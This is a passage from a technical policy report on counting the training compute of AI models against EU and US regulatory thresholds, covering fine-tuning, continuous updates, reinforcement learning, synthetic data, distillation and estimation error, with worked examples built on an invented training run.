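If the total compute for the example run's base model were unknown, the limit would be about seven times lower, and the 1.2×10^25 FLOP of continued pretraining would be enough to make the second company the provider. For Olmo 3, a third of the base model's total is 3.7×10^23 FLOP, about eleven times the limit that would apply if no one could work out the total. A company that passes on its weights without its compute figures therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers.

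The one-third test can also leave a model above the threshold without a responsible provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2×10^24. The total is now 1.1×10^25, but the second company does not become the provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company never trained a model above the threshold. A series of owners could raise the total further by each adding a little less than a third, and the guidelines don't cover repeated modifications. The Commission could still classify such a model as carrying systemic risk on its own initiative if the model's capabilities warranted it.

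When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified the model, because the weights may never leave the provider's computers. The Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor in such cases, so the provider should keep these jobs in its ancestry graph instead of treating them only as sales.

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting free, open models: their origins are often too poorly documented for a precise figure, and a freely available model sets a minimum for what anyone can already do. Regulators can deal with missing figures in other ways, as the Commission does with its substitute limits. The second reason makes sense if the aim is to measure what one developer added, but not if it is to find the most capable models. Under the exemption, a company that downloads a model trained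 with 9×10^25 FLOP and adds 2×10^25 would report only the 2×10^25, although the weights took 1.1×10^26 FLOP to produce.

Casper and colleagues recognise that a modest amount of further training can substantially change a highly capable model. They point to a vetoed 2024 California bill that had a separate threshold for further development of models it already covered, but they do not recommend a particular solution.

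They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners could not use the exemption to avoid a threshold by passing an open, half-trained model between them. Their six-month rule for a developer's own releases is easier to avoid. If the example run's developer published its base model and waited seven months before starting the next model, the developer would count 1.2×10^25 FLOP after continued pretraining instead of 8.4×10^25.

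An ancestry graph can work for all of these rules if each entry also records which company did the training, the date of any open release, and whether the figure is measured, estimated or unknown.

### Models updated continuously

A model can also cross a threshold through small updates, without any new run for a review to examine. Suppose the example run's developer trains Assistant every week on another 5×10^11 tokens of recent text (an invented figure). Each update adds 6×10^23 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of the 10^26 threshold, so no single update looks important. But Assistant starts only 1.6×10^25 FLOP below the threshold and crosses it with the 27th update, about six months later.

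Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes the idea of a separate "training run" ambiguous, and that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They suggest giving regulators a first notice three to four weeks before training begins and a fuller one when training is complete, but a model updated weekly has no obvious date for either.

Leading companies may already work in a similar way. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov infers from published loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining existing models across releases. He guesses, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Nesov is an outsider, and neither company has confirmed his inference in that discussion. If he is right, the computation total for Fable 5.2 must include all the pretraining of Fable 5.0.

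The evidence from Olmo 3 is firmer. After releasing the model, AllenAI continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training took about 113,000 chip-hours, roughly 12 per cent of the number used in the first pretraining stage. A developer that stopped counting compute at the original release would have left out all of these chip-hours.

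One solution is to check a model's total training computation at every release and each time the total grows by a fixed amount. The release checks cover the versions customers use, and the additional checks cover long periods of internal training between releases. This would fit the Commission's approach to risk assessment. The Commission expects assessment to continue throughout a model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

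The increment has to leave time for a review. At each check, the developer should start one if

current total + one increment + computation used while the review takes place ≥ threshold.

Suppose the developer checks Assistant's total after every 2×10^24 FLOP, and a review takes four weeks, during which updates add 2.4×10^24 FLOP. When the total reaches 9.6×10^25, adding both amounts gives 1.004×10^26, which is over the threshold, so the developer begins the review then, after 20 weeks of updates. The review ends after 24 weeks, three weeks before the model crosses the threshold. If the developer waited for the next check, at 9.8×10^25, the model would cross the threshold before the review ended.

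A model that receives updates for years will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if the updates only replace old facts with new ones. Its total computation may then overstate how capable it is. This is a reason to shorten the review for a model that has barely changed, but not to reset the count, because a developer could describe almost any training as an update.

Merges need a separate check because they can add a lot to a model's total while using almost no new computation. When the developer averages Coder into Assistant, the model's total rises at once from 8.4×10^25 to 9.0×10^25 FLOP, as much as ten weeks of updates would add.

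## Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

An ancestry graph traces weights from one checkpoint to the next. In reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and distillation, much of the computation produces text or scores rather than weights, and another program then trains a model on them. This makes the computation in these stages the hardest to attribute to a particular model. The text may come from machines that the company's records label as serving customers, several models may train on it, and the developer may discard much of it.

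Training and inference, which means running a trained model, also leave different records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts the long jobs typical of training with the many small, often automated requests that a finished model receives. The paper describes the EU's AI Act as silent on inference. That is fair for a model that customers are using, but the European Commission does count inference that produces training data.

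### One step of reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each problem, and the training program compares their scores. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) normally used 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 rollouts, per training step.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it about six. The total is

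C ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T

where P is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens generated and T is the number of tokens trained on.

In the example run, the total for Assistant, the version with continued pretraining, is 8.4×10^25 FLOP so far. The developer now applies reinforcement learning to Assistant, which generates 5×10^12 rollout tokens (an invented figure) and trains on each token once.

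| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 2 × (2×10^11) × (5×10^12) | 0.2×10^25 |
| Learning from them | 6 × (2×10^11) × (5×10^12) | 0.6×10^25 |
| New total for Assistant | 8.4×10^25 + 0.8×10^25 | 9.2×10^25 |

Using the pretraining formula alone would leave out generation, which accounts for a quarter of this stage's computation. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares the stages by converting reinforcement learning into the number of midtraining tokens that would require the same computation. By the arithmetic above, Assistant's rollouts require as much computation as ordinary training on 6.7×10^12 tokens.

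Developers do not always train on every rollout. Many methods subtract the average score for a problem from each answer's score. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from those answers. Khatri and colleagues filter out such problems, but only after the chips have generated the answers. If Assistant trained on only half of its rollout tokens, the stage would take 0.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 0.8×10^25, and generation would make up 40 per cent of it. If a model trained on only one answer in a hundred, generation would make up 97 per cent of the stage's computation, a share similar to AlphaGo Zero's.

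The rules may differ on whether unused rollouts count. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, and the same reasoning applies to discarded rollouts. Erben and colleagues would let a developer exclude outputs that are never used to calculate a weight update.

Tests can also be mistaken for training rollouts. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues had the model answer 1,000 separate problems 16 times each to measure its progress. This added 16,000 answers for every 76,800 training rollouts, or about 21 per cent more generation. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, so a developer that wants to use this exclusion must label test requests when it sends them.

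The tokens a model reads also add to the computation. Processing a problem statement, or a web page that an AI agent opens, takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Counting only output tokens would therefore greatly understate the computation done by an agent that reads long documents and writes short replies.

### Scoring the answers

Assistant's developer scores answers with a simple program that runs code or compares final numbers, which takes almost no floating-point arithmetic. Other developers use a reward model, a separate neural network that rates answers. For each token it reads, the reward model performs about two floating-point operations per parameter.

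Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the computation into generation, learning and scoring. They trained small sets of added weights on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model, learning took about 72 per cent of the computation in the best runs with rule-based scores, but about 44 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model was larger than the model being trained, so it took more than twice as many operations to read a token as the smaller model took to generate one. These percentages come from small experiments and probably don't apply to frontier models, but a large developer could record its computation under the same three headings.

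A reward model of Assistant's size that scored every rollout would add 0.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission exempts the training of reward models but doesn't mention their use. Its general rule probably covers this scoring, as do the rules proposed by Erben and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues.

The Commission appears to disagree with Erben and colleagues about value functions, models that predict the score an answer will receive. Developers often train them alongside the main model. The Commission lists value functions among the auxiliary models whose training a provider need not count. Erben and colleagues would count the training of an auxiliary model when that model and the main model depend on each other. For a value function of Assistant's size that trained on every rollout, counting this training would add about 0.6×10^25 FLOP, as much as Assistant's own learning.

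### Why chip-hours overstate generation

Generating text uses a much smaller share of a chip's peak rate than training does. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. Each generated token depends on the one before it, so the chips have to read the active weights from memory again for every new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

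Generating many answers together makes better use of the chips, because they can read each weight once and use it for all the answers. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each answer needs two operations with it, so generating 32 answers at once allows 32 operations per byte. If the example run's chips can read 4×10^12 bytes per second (another invented figure), they need 250 operations per byte to reach their peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. With 32 answers, they cannot exceed 13 per cent of that peak. The real rate would be lower, because the chips must also read stored results for the earlier tokens of each answer. Short answers also finish early, which can leave chips idle until the long ones are done.

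Khatri and colleagues do not give a utilisation rate, but it can be roughly estimated from their other figures. Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. With 768 rollouts per step and at most 16,384 tokens in each, generation and learning together would take no more than 6×10^21 FLOP. At their 16-bit peak of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 9×10^23 FLOP in that time, so the run used less than 1 per cent of the peak. The study also tested batches about two and a half times larger, which would raise the estimate to about 2 per cent. Including attention would raise it a little more, and a commercial run on a larger model may be far more efficient. Even so, assuming a typical pretraining utilisation rate would greatly overestimate the computation used by a run like this one.

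The error could push the example run's estimated total over its threshold. If its chips generate rollouts at 5 per cent of their peak rate, generation takes 11.1 million chip-hours, compared with 4.2 million for learning. An accountant who applied the pretraining rate of 40 per cent to all of those hours would estimate generation at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, eight times the real figure, and the run's total at 1.06×10^26 FLOP.

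Counting tokens avoids this problem. A developer that has only chip-hour records should at least use separate rates for generation and learning, which is easy when the two run on different chips, as in Khatri and colleagues' work.

### Generation on serving machines

When rollouts come from a service that also answers customers, the scheduler's log may show only one long serving job.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that would partly solve this problem. AI companies would record all their workloads and, for every use of a model, fill in a field called "Feeds into training?". The proposal classes rollouts as internal inference, together with evaluations and the coding agents that staff use, so a total for that category would mix work that counts toward a threshold with work that does not. It lists answers to customers separately if the company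 later trains on them. In an illustrative disclosure, these answers use 2 per cent of the company's compute, and other answers to customers use 19 per cent.

Dean and Larsen want to verify whether companies are slowing AI development, so they measure GPU-hours and need to know only whether an output feeds into training. For a compute threshold, the developer also needs to know which model the output feeds into, so a list of run identifiers would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

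Nobody can fill in this field reliably when a request arrives, because the company may decide months later to train on old conversations. It is safer to record the link when a team builds a dataset. The dataset's record should list the requests or generation jobs that its contents came from, and each training job's record should list the datasets it used.

It is unclear whether the computation used to generate answers for customers should count when those answers are later used for training. The answers contribute to the new model's capabilities, but the company generated them to provide a service. The amount of computation may be too small to matter. If Assistant trained on 10^11 tokens of its own answers to customers, generating them would have taken 4×10^22 FLOP, or 0.04 per cent of the 10^26 threshold.

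### Synthetic data

Suppose that a model of the same size as the example run's wrote the 10^13 tokens used in Assistant's continued pretraining. The total already includes the 1.2×10^25 FLOP used to train on them. Generating them took another

2 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 0.4×10^25 FLOP,

which raises Assistant's total to 9.6×10^25.

Under the Commission's rule, this computation counts if the data is not public. If the developer had discarded more than half of the generated tokens and kept 10^13, the total would exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding reusable synthetic data, which would leave the total at 9.2×10^25.

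They argue that such data keeps its value and can train quite different models, so generating it is more like compiling a dataset than training. They also want the count to treat companies that generate their own data the same as those that acquire it elsewhere. The computation used to generate data can be very hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, was made using 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. Discarded answers make tracing harder still, because a developer may generate 10 or 100 answers for each one it keeps.

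These problems are serious for acquired data but much smaller for a developer that generates its own, because its software can count every token, including any the developer discards. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts, so a provider in Europe cannot safely follow their recommendation.

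The Commission exempts public synthetic data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could therefore lower a model's count by publishing its synthetic data. If Assistant's developer published its 10^13 synthetic tokens, the model's count would fall from 9.6×10^25 to 9.2×10^25 FLOP without any change to the model. The rule Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's own recent releases would prevent this if the developer had published the data shortly before the project began.

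For text bought from another company's model, Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate of the computation used to generate it, based on the market value of compute. For example, if a developer pays $1 million and a chip-hour costs $2 (both figures invented), the seller could not have used more than 500,000 chip-hours without making a loss. On chips like those in the example run, 500,000 chip-hours would provide at most 1.8×10^24 FLOP, or 9×10^22 FLOP at 5 per cent utilisation.

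The Commission gives no formula for data that several models use. It makes sense to enter the dataset in the ancestry graph with the computation used to generate it, including rejected samples, and to add to each model's total the computation for the part it used. The developer should not divide this computation by the number of models, because a model learns no less from a text when another model also trains on it. Dividing it would also let a developer lower a large model's total by training several small ones on the same data.

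If Coder, the other product built on the example run's base, trained on a fifth of the 10^13 tokens, its share would be 0.08×10^25 FLOP, and Assistant's would still be 0.4×10^25. If the two were merged, the dataset would count only once, as 0.4×10^25 FLOP rather than the sum of the two shares, 0.48×10^25.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The teacher often supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than a finished text. The computation consists of training the teacher, running it to produce these outputs, and training the student.

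Suppose the example run's developer distils Assistant into a student with 2×10^10 parameters, using 10^13 tokens of existing text. Training the student takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Assistant has ten times as many parameters and performs a forward pass on every token, which takes 4×10^24. (The chips can do this efficiently, because the text already exists.)

| What counts | Basis | Student's total (invented) |
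|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Narrow reading of SB 53 | 1.2×10^24 FLOP |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | Commission's general rule; Erben and colleagues | 5.2×10^24 FLOP |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | Casper and colleagues | At least 1.01×10^26 FLOP |

The largest total, 84 times the smallest, puts the student model above the 10^26 threshold, while the other two put it below the EU's 10^25 threshold. SB 53's list is only a minimum, so the narrow reading may not hold.

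The Commission's rules exempt the teacher's training from the student's total when the student learns from the teacher's outputs, but not when it inherits the teacher's weights. If the developer had made the student by removing layers from Assistant and then distilling, the student's total would include Assistant's training because the student would have started from Assistant's weights.

Erben and colleagues count the computation for a teacher's probabilities because they regard these as specific to the model in training, but they exclude the computation for finished text because other models can use it. This distinction makes sense when the student writes an answer and the teacher grades each word, since the grades depend on the student's current state. It makes less sense when a fixed teacher reads a fixed text, as in the example, because a developer could store those probabilities and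 use them to train another student with the same vocabulary.

In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI argues that training compute becomes a steadily worse guide to capability when it leaves out distillation, synthetic data and reward models. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta also distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one. Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data, so they are not directly comparable with a total under the Commission's rule.

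As Epoch AI notes, the computation used to train a student can be a poor guide to its capability. But adding all of the teacher's training computation overstates that capability. In the example, the small model gets a higher total than Assistant, although it is a tenth of the size and probably weaker. A better approach is to record the teacher in the ancestry graph with a separate type of link and report its total next to the student's. A regulator could then examine students whose teachers exceeded a threshold without treating the sum as a measure of the student.

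### The size of these stages

Microsoft's phi-4, from 2024, is an early example of training on synthetic data and is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took compute equal to about 25 per cent of its pretraining budget, but describes the model as an extreme case because so much of its training data was synthetic.

Published estimates of the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, differ by a factor of five. Epoch AI puts it at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent, citing DeepSeek's paper, which reported 100,000 GPU-hours. That percentage implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so it seems to compare hours rather than operations. Generation involves less arithmetic per hour than pretraining, so the share of operations was probably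 even lower, which makes the lower estimate more credible. It also casts doubt on the figure of roughly 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 that Erben and colleagues took from an earlier Epoch AI article.

Reinforcement learning budgets grew during 2025. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Their own study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including the 100,000-hour run. That run matched R1-Zero in GPU-hours, but it trained a much smaller model on newer chips with about two and a half times the peak rate. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's post-training budget was more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

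Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pretraining compute. It estimated that this stage had used less than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining for o1, so one or two more tenfold increases would have closed the gap. Growth could not have continued at that rate for long afterwards, because reinforcement learning would have needed more chips than the companies had. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 shows that a developer could still release a leading open model at the end of 2025 while using much less compute for this stage than for pretraining, though it doesn't show how much American companies were using.

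In two recent papers, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a model of a given size grew with the budget. For larger models, however, further reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts, and sometimes reduced it slightly. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that pretraining should get the largest share and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows. Neither paper shows how companies divide their compute.

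A small share of a model's training computation can still have a large effect on its performance. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, and believes, but is not certain, that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77 per cent, partly because o1 also generates a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

Because these shares vary so much, a developer cannot estimate the computation used in these stages by adding a standard percentage to pretraining. In the example run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data add 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 17 per cent of the original pretraining. If they had added 25 per cent, as phi-4's synthetic data did on its own, Assistant's total would be 1.02×10^26 FLOP.

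## Estimation error and decisions near a threshold

Assistant, which the example run's developer built with continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, has an estimated total of 9.2×10^25 FLOP without its synthetic data and 9.6×10^25 with it. Both estimates are below the 10^26 threshold, but if the true total is just over 4 per cent higher than the larger estimate, Assistant has already crossed the threshold. The developer needs to know how large the error could be before it can decide whether to start a review.

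### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from job to job. The chips' readings may be slightly too high in one job and slightly too low in the next, so the errors partly cancel when the developer adds the jobs together. If n jobs of equal size each have an independent random error of r, then

random error of the total = r ÷ √n.

If each of the example run's 13 week-long jobs had a random error of 10 per cent, the error in their total would be about 3 per cent, because the errors would partly cancel. Errors cancel less when one job is much larger than the others. If a single job accounted for half of the computation, the total's error would be at least half of that job's error.

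A systematic error pushes every job in the same direction, so adding more jobs does not reduce it. A wrong peak rate that doubles the estimate for one job also doubles the total for a thousand. Systematic errors also tend to be much larger than random ones. The table ranks several sources of systematic error by their effect on the example run's pretraining total. The exceptions are the row on missing stages, which refers to Assistant's total, and the row on attention, which refers to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

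| Source of error | Type | Calculated total as a share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the last attempt at each job | Systematic | 2% |
| Using GPU utilisation instead of MFU | Systematic | 225% |
| Using the FP8 peak rate with 16-bit utilisation | Systematic | 200% |
| Counting full recomputation | Systematic | 133% |
| Leaving out every stage after pretraining | Systematic | 75% |
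| Applying training utilisation to idle hours | Systematic | 110% |
| Leaving attention out of the formula | Systematic | 94% |
| Errors of 10% in each of 13 jobs | Random | 97–103% |

Systematic errors can also cancel out, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the method is right. For example, a developer that counted recomputation and left out every stage after pretraining would calculate 7.2×10^25 × 8/6 = 9.6×10^25 FLOP, which happens to be Assistant's correct total.

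*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to deciding whether a measured quantity is within a limit, assumes that people have already corrected every significant systematic effect they know of. For training compute, making these corrections is most of the work. The calculations below cover only the error that remains afterwards, so they would give false confidence to a developer that had made one of the larger mistakes in the table.

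Better measurement would not resolve uncertainty about the counting rule. The totals of 9.2×10^25 and 9.6×10^25 differ because only some rules count synthetic data. The developer should keep both totals, each with its own margin of error.

### Combining errors

From here on, an error of 10 per cent means a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true figure is within 10 per cent of the estimate about 68 per cent of the time and within 20 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

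The hardware method multiplies its inputs. For a product of independent inputs, NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a simple rule: square the relative errors, add them, and take the square root. Suppose the example run's developer has errors of 2 per cent in chip-hours, 8 per cent in utilisation and 5 per cent in matching jobs to runs. These are invented figures. Together they give

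√(2² + 8² + 5²) = √93 = 9.6 per cent, or about 10 per cent.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error, which here is the error in utilisation. Halving it would reduce the combined error to 6.7 per cent, while perfect records of chip-hours would reduce it only to 9.4 per cent. This developer should therefore work on the chips' counters before improving the scheduler's log.

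The rule fails when errors are correlated. NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* includes covariances, which are extra terms for related errors. For example, unsynchronised clocks can cause readings to be matched to the wrong job and also distort that job's utilisation. If the errors in utilisation and matching had a correlation of 0.5, the sum under the square root would grow by 2 × 0.5 × 8 × 5 = 40, and the combined error would be 11.5 per cent. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, they would add up to 15 per cent.

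Related errors can also cancel, as an overcount of chips does when the developer takes utilisation from the training program's own MFU.

Adding up stages raises the same problem. Assistant's total consists of 7.2×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.2×10^25 for continued pretraining, 0.8×10^25 for reinforcement learning and 0.4×10^25 for synthetic data. If each stage had an independent error of 10 per cent, the errors would partly cancel and the total's error would be 7.7 per cent. But if the developer used the same number of active parameters for every stage and that number was wrong by 10 per cent, the errors would not cancel and the total would also be wrong by 10 per cent. Errors in small stages affect the total less. With independent errors, raising the reinforcement learning error from 10 to 50 per cent would increase the total's error only from 7.7 to 8.7 per cent.

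Matching errors are also more likely to make the estimate too low than too high, because a developer is more likely to miss a job than to count one that never ran. A developer that knows some jobs are missing should add its best guess of their computation to the estimate instead of relying on the margin to cover them.

### The chance that Assistant has crossed

With an error of 10 per cent, the distance from an estimate E to a threshold T, measured in standard deviations, is

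z = (T − E) ÷ (0.1 × E).

The chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is the share of the bell curve more than z standard deviations above its centre.

| Stage completed (invented figures) | Estimate | z | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2×10^25 | 3.9 | Less than 0.01% |
| Continued pretraining | 8.4×10^25 | 1.9 | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.2×10^25 | 0.87 | 19% |
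| The same, with synthetic data | 9.6×10^25 | 0.42 | 34% |

A developer that simply compared the estimate with the threshold would not review Assistant in any of these rows. OIML calls this rule simple acceptance, and points out that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50 per cent when the measurement is very close to the limit. The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin that moves the point of decision to one side of the limit. To keep the chance of a missed crossing below 5 per cent, z must be at least 1.64, so a review has to start when the estimate reaches

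10^26 ÷ (1 + 1.64 × 0.1) = 8.6×10^25 FLOP.

If the rule excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data, Assistant reaches that figure a quarter of the way through reinforcement learning. If the rule includes it, and the developer generated all the data in advance, Assistant reaches the figure earlier, after five sixths of its continued pretraining.

The starting point depends on the size of the error and the risk the developer will accept:

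| Error in the estimate | 10% chance of a missed crossing | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4×10^25 | 9.2×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 |
| 10% | 8.9×10^25 | 8.6×10^25 | 8.1×10^25 |
| 20% | 8.0×10^25 | 7.5×10^25 | 6.8×10^25 |

Reducing the error from 10 to 5 per cent lets the developer train for about another week on 25,000 chips before the review has to start. With an error of 20 per cent and a 1 per cent risk, the review would begin before pretraining had finished.

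How often a developer makes the wrong decision also depends on how many of its models are near the threshold, and developers have a reason to plan runs that stop just short of it. A model with an estimate of 9.9×10^25 has a 46 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. A developer that stopped 20 models at 8.6×10^25 would expect one of them to exceed it, and many more could if the estimates shared a systematic error.

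A regulator considering a fine might want a safety margin above the limit. In an example from OIML, police use a radar with an error of 2 per cent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. With an error of 10 per cent, being equally sure that a training run exceeded a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require an estimate of 1.45×10^26 FLOP. A developer shouldn't rely on that margin to exceed the threshold, because a regulator that obtained the developer's records could reduce the error.

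### The 30 per cent and 5 per cent allowances

The European Commission lets providers estimate computation by any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9.6×10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.7×10^24 to 1.25×10^25, and the top of that range is over the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The margin applies only to the EU's own thresholds, so a developer can't rely on it for the American threshold of 10^26.

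The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be and doesn't let providers report less than their best estimate. A provider whose best estimate is 1.2×10^25 can't report 9.5×10^24 just because the two figures are less than 30 per cent apart. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete, and it expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

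The Commission does not state how often an estimate must fall within the margin. In the example run, the developer's estimate would fall within it 99.7 per cent of the time with an error of 10 per cent, and about 95 per cent of the time with an error of 15 per cent. A developer that treated 30 per cent as the largest possible error, and wanted no risk of crossing the threshold unnoticed, would have to start its review at 7.7×10^25.

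Reporting to two significant figures can hide the fact that a model is slightly above the threshold. For example, a provider that has calculated 1.04×10^25 FLOP reports 1.0×10^25. The provider should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

The 5 per cent allowance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* covers deliberate simplifications in a formula, such as ignoring the vocabulary table, normalisation steps and the small networks that assign tokens to experts. The Commission's margin applies to the overall error, including errors from missing job records and incorrect utilisation figures. A developer could therefore meet the Forum's standard and still be wrong by 50 per cent because it left a cluster out of its count.

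The Forum's allowance is strict by comparison. Erben and colleagues consider the short formula's 6 per cent shortfall for Llama 3.1 405B small, but it exceeds that allowance. Even a 5 per cent error can matter, because these simplifications all leave operations out and so make the count too low. If a count of 9.6×10^25 omits 5 per cent of the operations, the full count is 1.01×10^26, which is above a threshold of 10^26. Near a threshold, the developer should add the omitted operations back before considering any other error.

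### Averaging two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers calculate total computation with both the hardware method and the model method, then average the results. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex. If the two methods gave 8×10^25 and 1.2×10^26 FLOP, the geometric mean would be about 9.8×10^25 FLOP and the harmonic mean 9.6×10^25 FLOP.

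| Rule | Calculation, in units of 10^25 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 8 × 12 ÷ (8 + 12) | 9.6×10^25 |
| Geometric mean | √(8 × 12) | 9.8×10^25 |
| Ordinary mean | (8 + 12) ÷ 2 | 10^26 |
| Higher estimate | 12 | 1.2×10^26 |

The harmonic mean is always the lowest of the three averages when the estimates differ, so it favours the provider. Erben and colleagues say only that it is more robust. They give a better argument for the geometric mean, which treats ratios symmetrically. Here it is 22 per cent above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is 22 per cent above it. This symmetry suits errors that multiply the total, such as a wrong peak rate. They also call the geometric mean more conservative, but it is lower than the ordinary mean, so a cautious regulator would not choose it.

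The disagreement between the two estimates matters more than how they are averaged. If each method had an independent error of 10 per cent, estimates this far apart would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so one of them probably contains a mistake. Averaging would keep about half of that mistake in the total. For instance, if the hardware estimate had included full recomputation, removing that would lower the estimate from 1.2×10^26 to 9×10^25, much closer to the other figure.

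Erben and colleagues also want large gaps to prompt a closer look, but they suggest that regulators treat only implausible gaps, such as those of more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. That standard is far too loose for a developer's own check. Until the developer has explained a gap, it should use the higher estimate to decide whether a review is needed.

When two independent estimates agree within their errors, a weighted average is better than any of these means. The usual method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its error. If the model method gives 9.4×10^25 with an error of 5 per cent and the hardware method gives 9.9×10^25 with an error of 10 per cent, the first estimate gets about four fifths of the weight, and the average is 9.5×10^25 with an error of about 4.5 per cent.

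### When a developer can know

The EU's two-week notice period can begin as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues divide development into six points at which a provider knows progressively more about the final total:

| Point | Usual timing | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Largest amount of compute available, rough model size |
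| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Design, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | Final total |

The report says the best time for a provider to give notice is when it commits resources, because it is then confident of its estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. However, the report's timings are inconsistent. Elsewhere, it predicts that developers will be sufficiently certain one to three weeks before pretraining, yet it recommends a first notice three to four weeks before. The difference affects the legal deadline. The law requires providers to act without delay, but one that knows three weeks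 ahead that it will cross the threshold must notify the Commission at least a week before training starts, while one that knows only three days ahead has until the eleventh day of training.

How early a developer can know whether a run will cross a threshold depends just as much on how far the planned compute is from that threshold. Even if the example run's planned 7.2×10^25 FLOP were three times too high, the run would use 2.4×10^25, still well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer can know during infrastructure planning that it will cross. A company that plans 9.6×10^24 may remain unsure until training is nearly over. The Commission asks for a notice when a crossing is "reasonably likely" but doesn't say what probability that means. A 34 per cent chance may or may not be enough, so a company in that position would be wise to ask the regulator.

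### A procedure

A developer can manage all of this with one forecast that it keeps up to date.

1. **Forecast before the run.** Add up every planned stage, including synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and attach an error to the total. For Assistant the forecast is 9.6×10^25, so the developer knows before pretraining that it will need a review for the 10^26 threshold, and can book the reviewers.
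2. **Update during the run.** Each day, add the computation measured so far to the computation still planned. A change of plan counts on the day someone approves it. If the pretraining team gets permission to train on another 5×10^12 tokens, the forecast rises by 6×10^24 to 1.02×10^26 immediately, perhaps months before the chips do the work.
3. **Warn at a set fraction.** At 70 per cent of the threshold, which the example run reaches about two days before the end of pretraining, engineers check the formula, the peak rate and the list of jobs. This is the time to find systematic errors.
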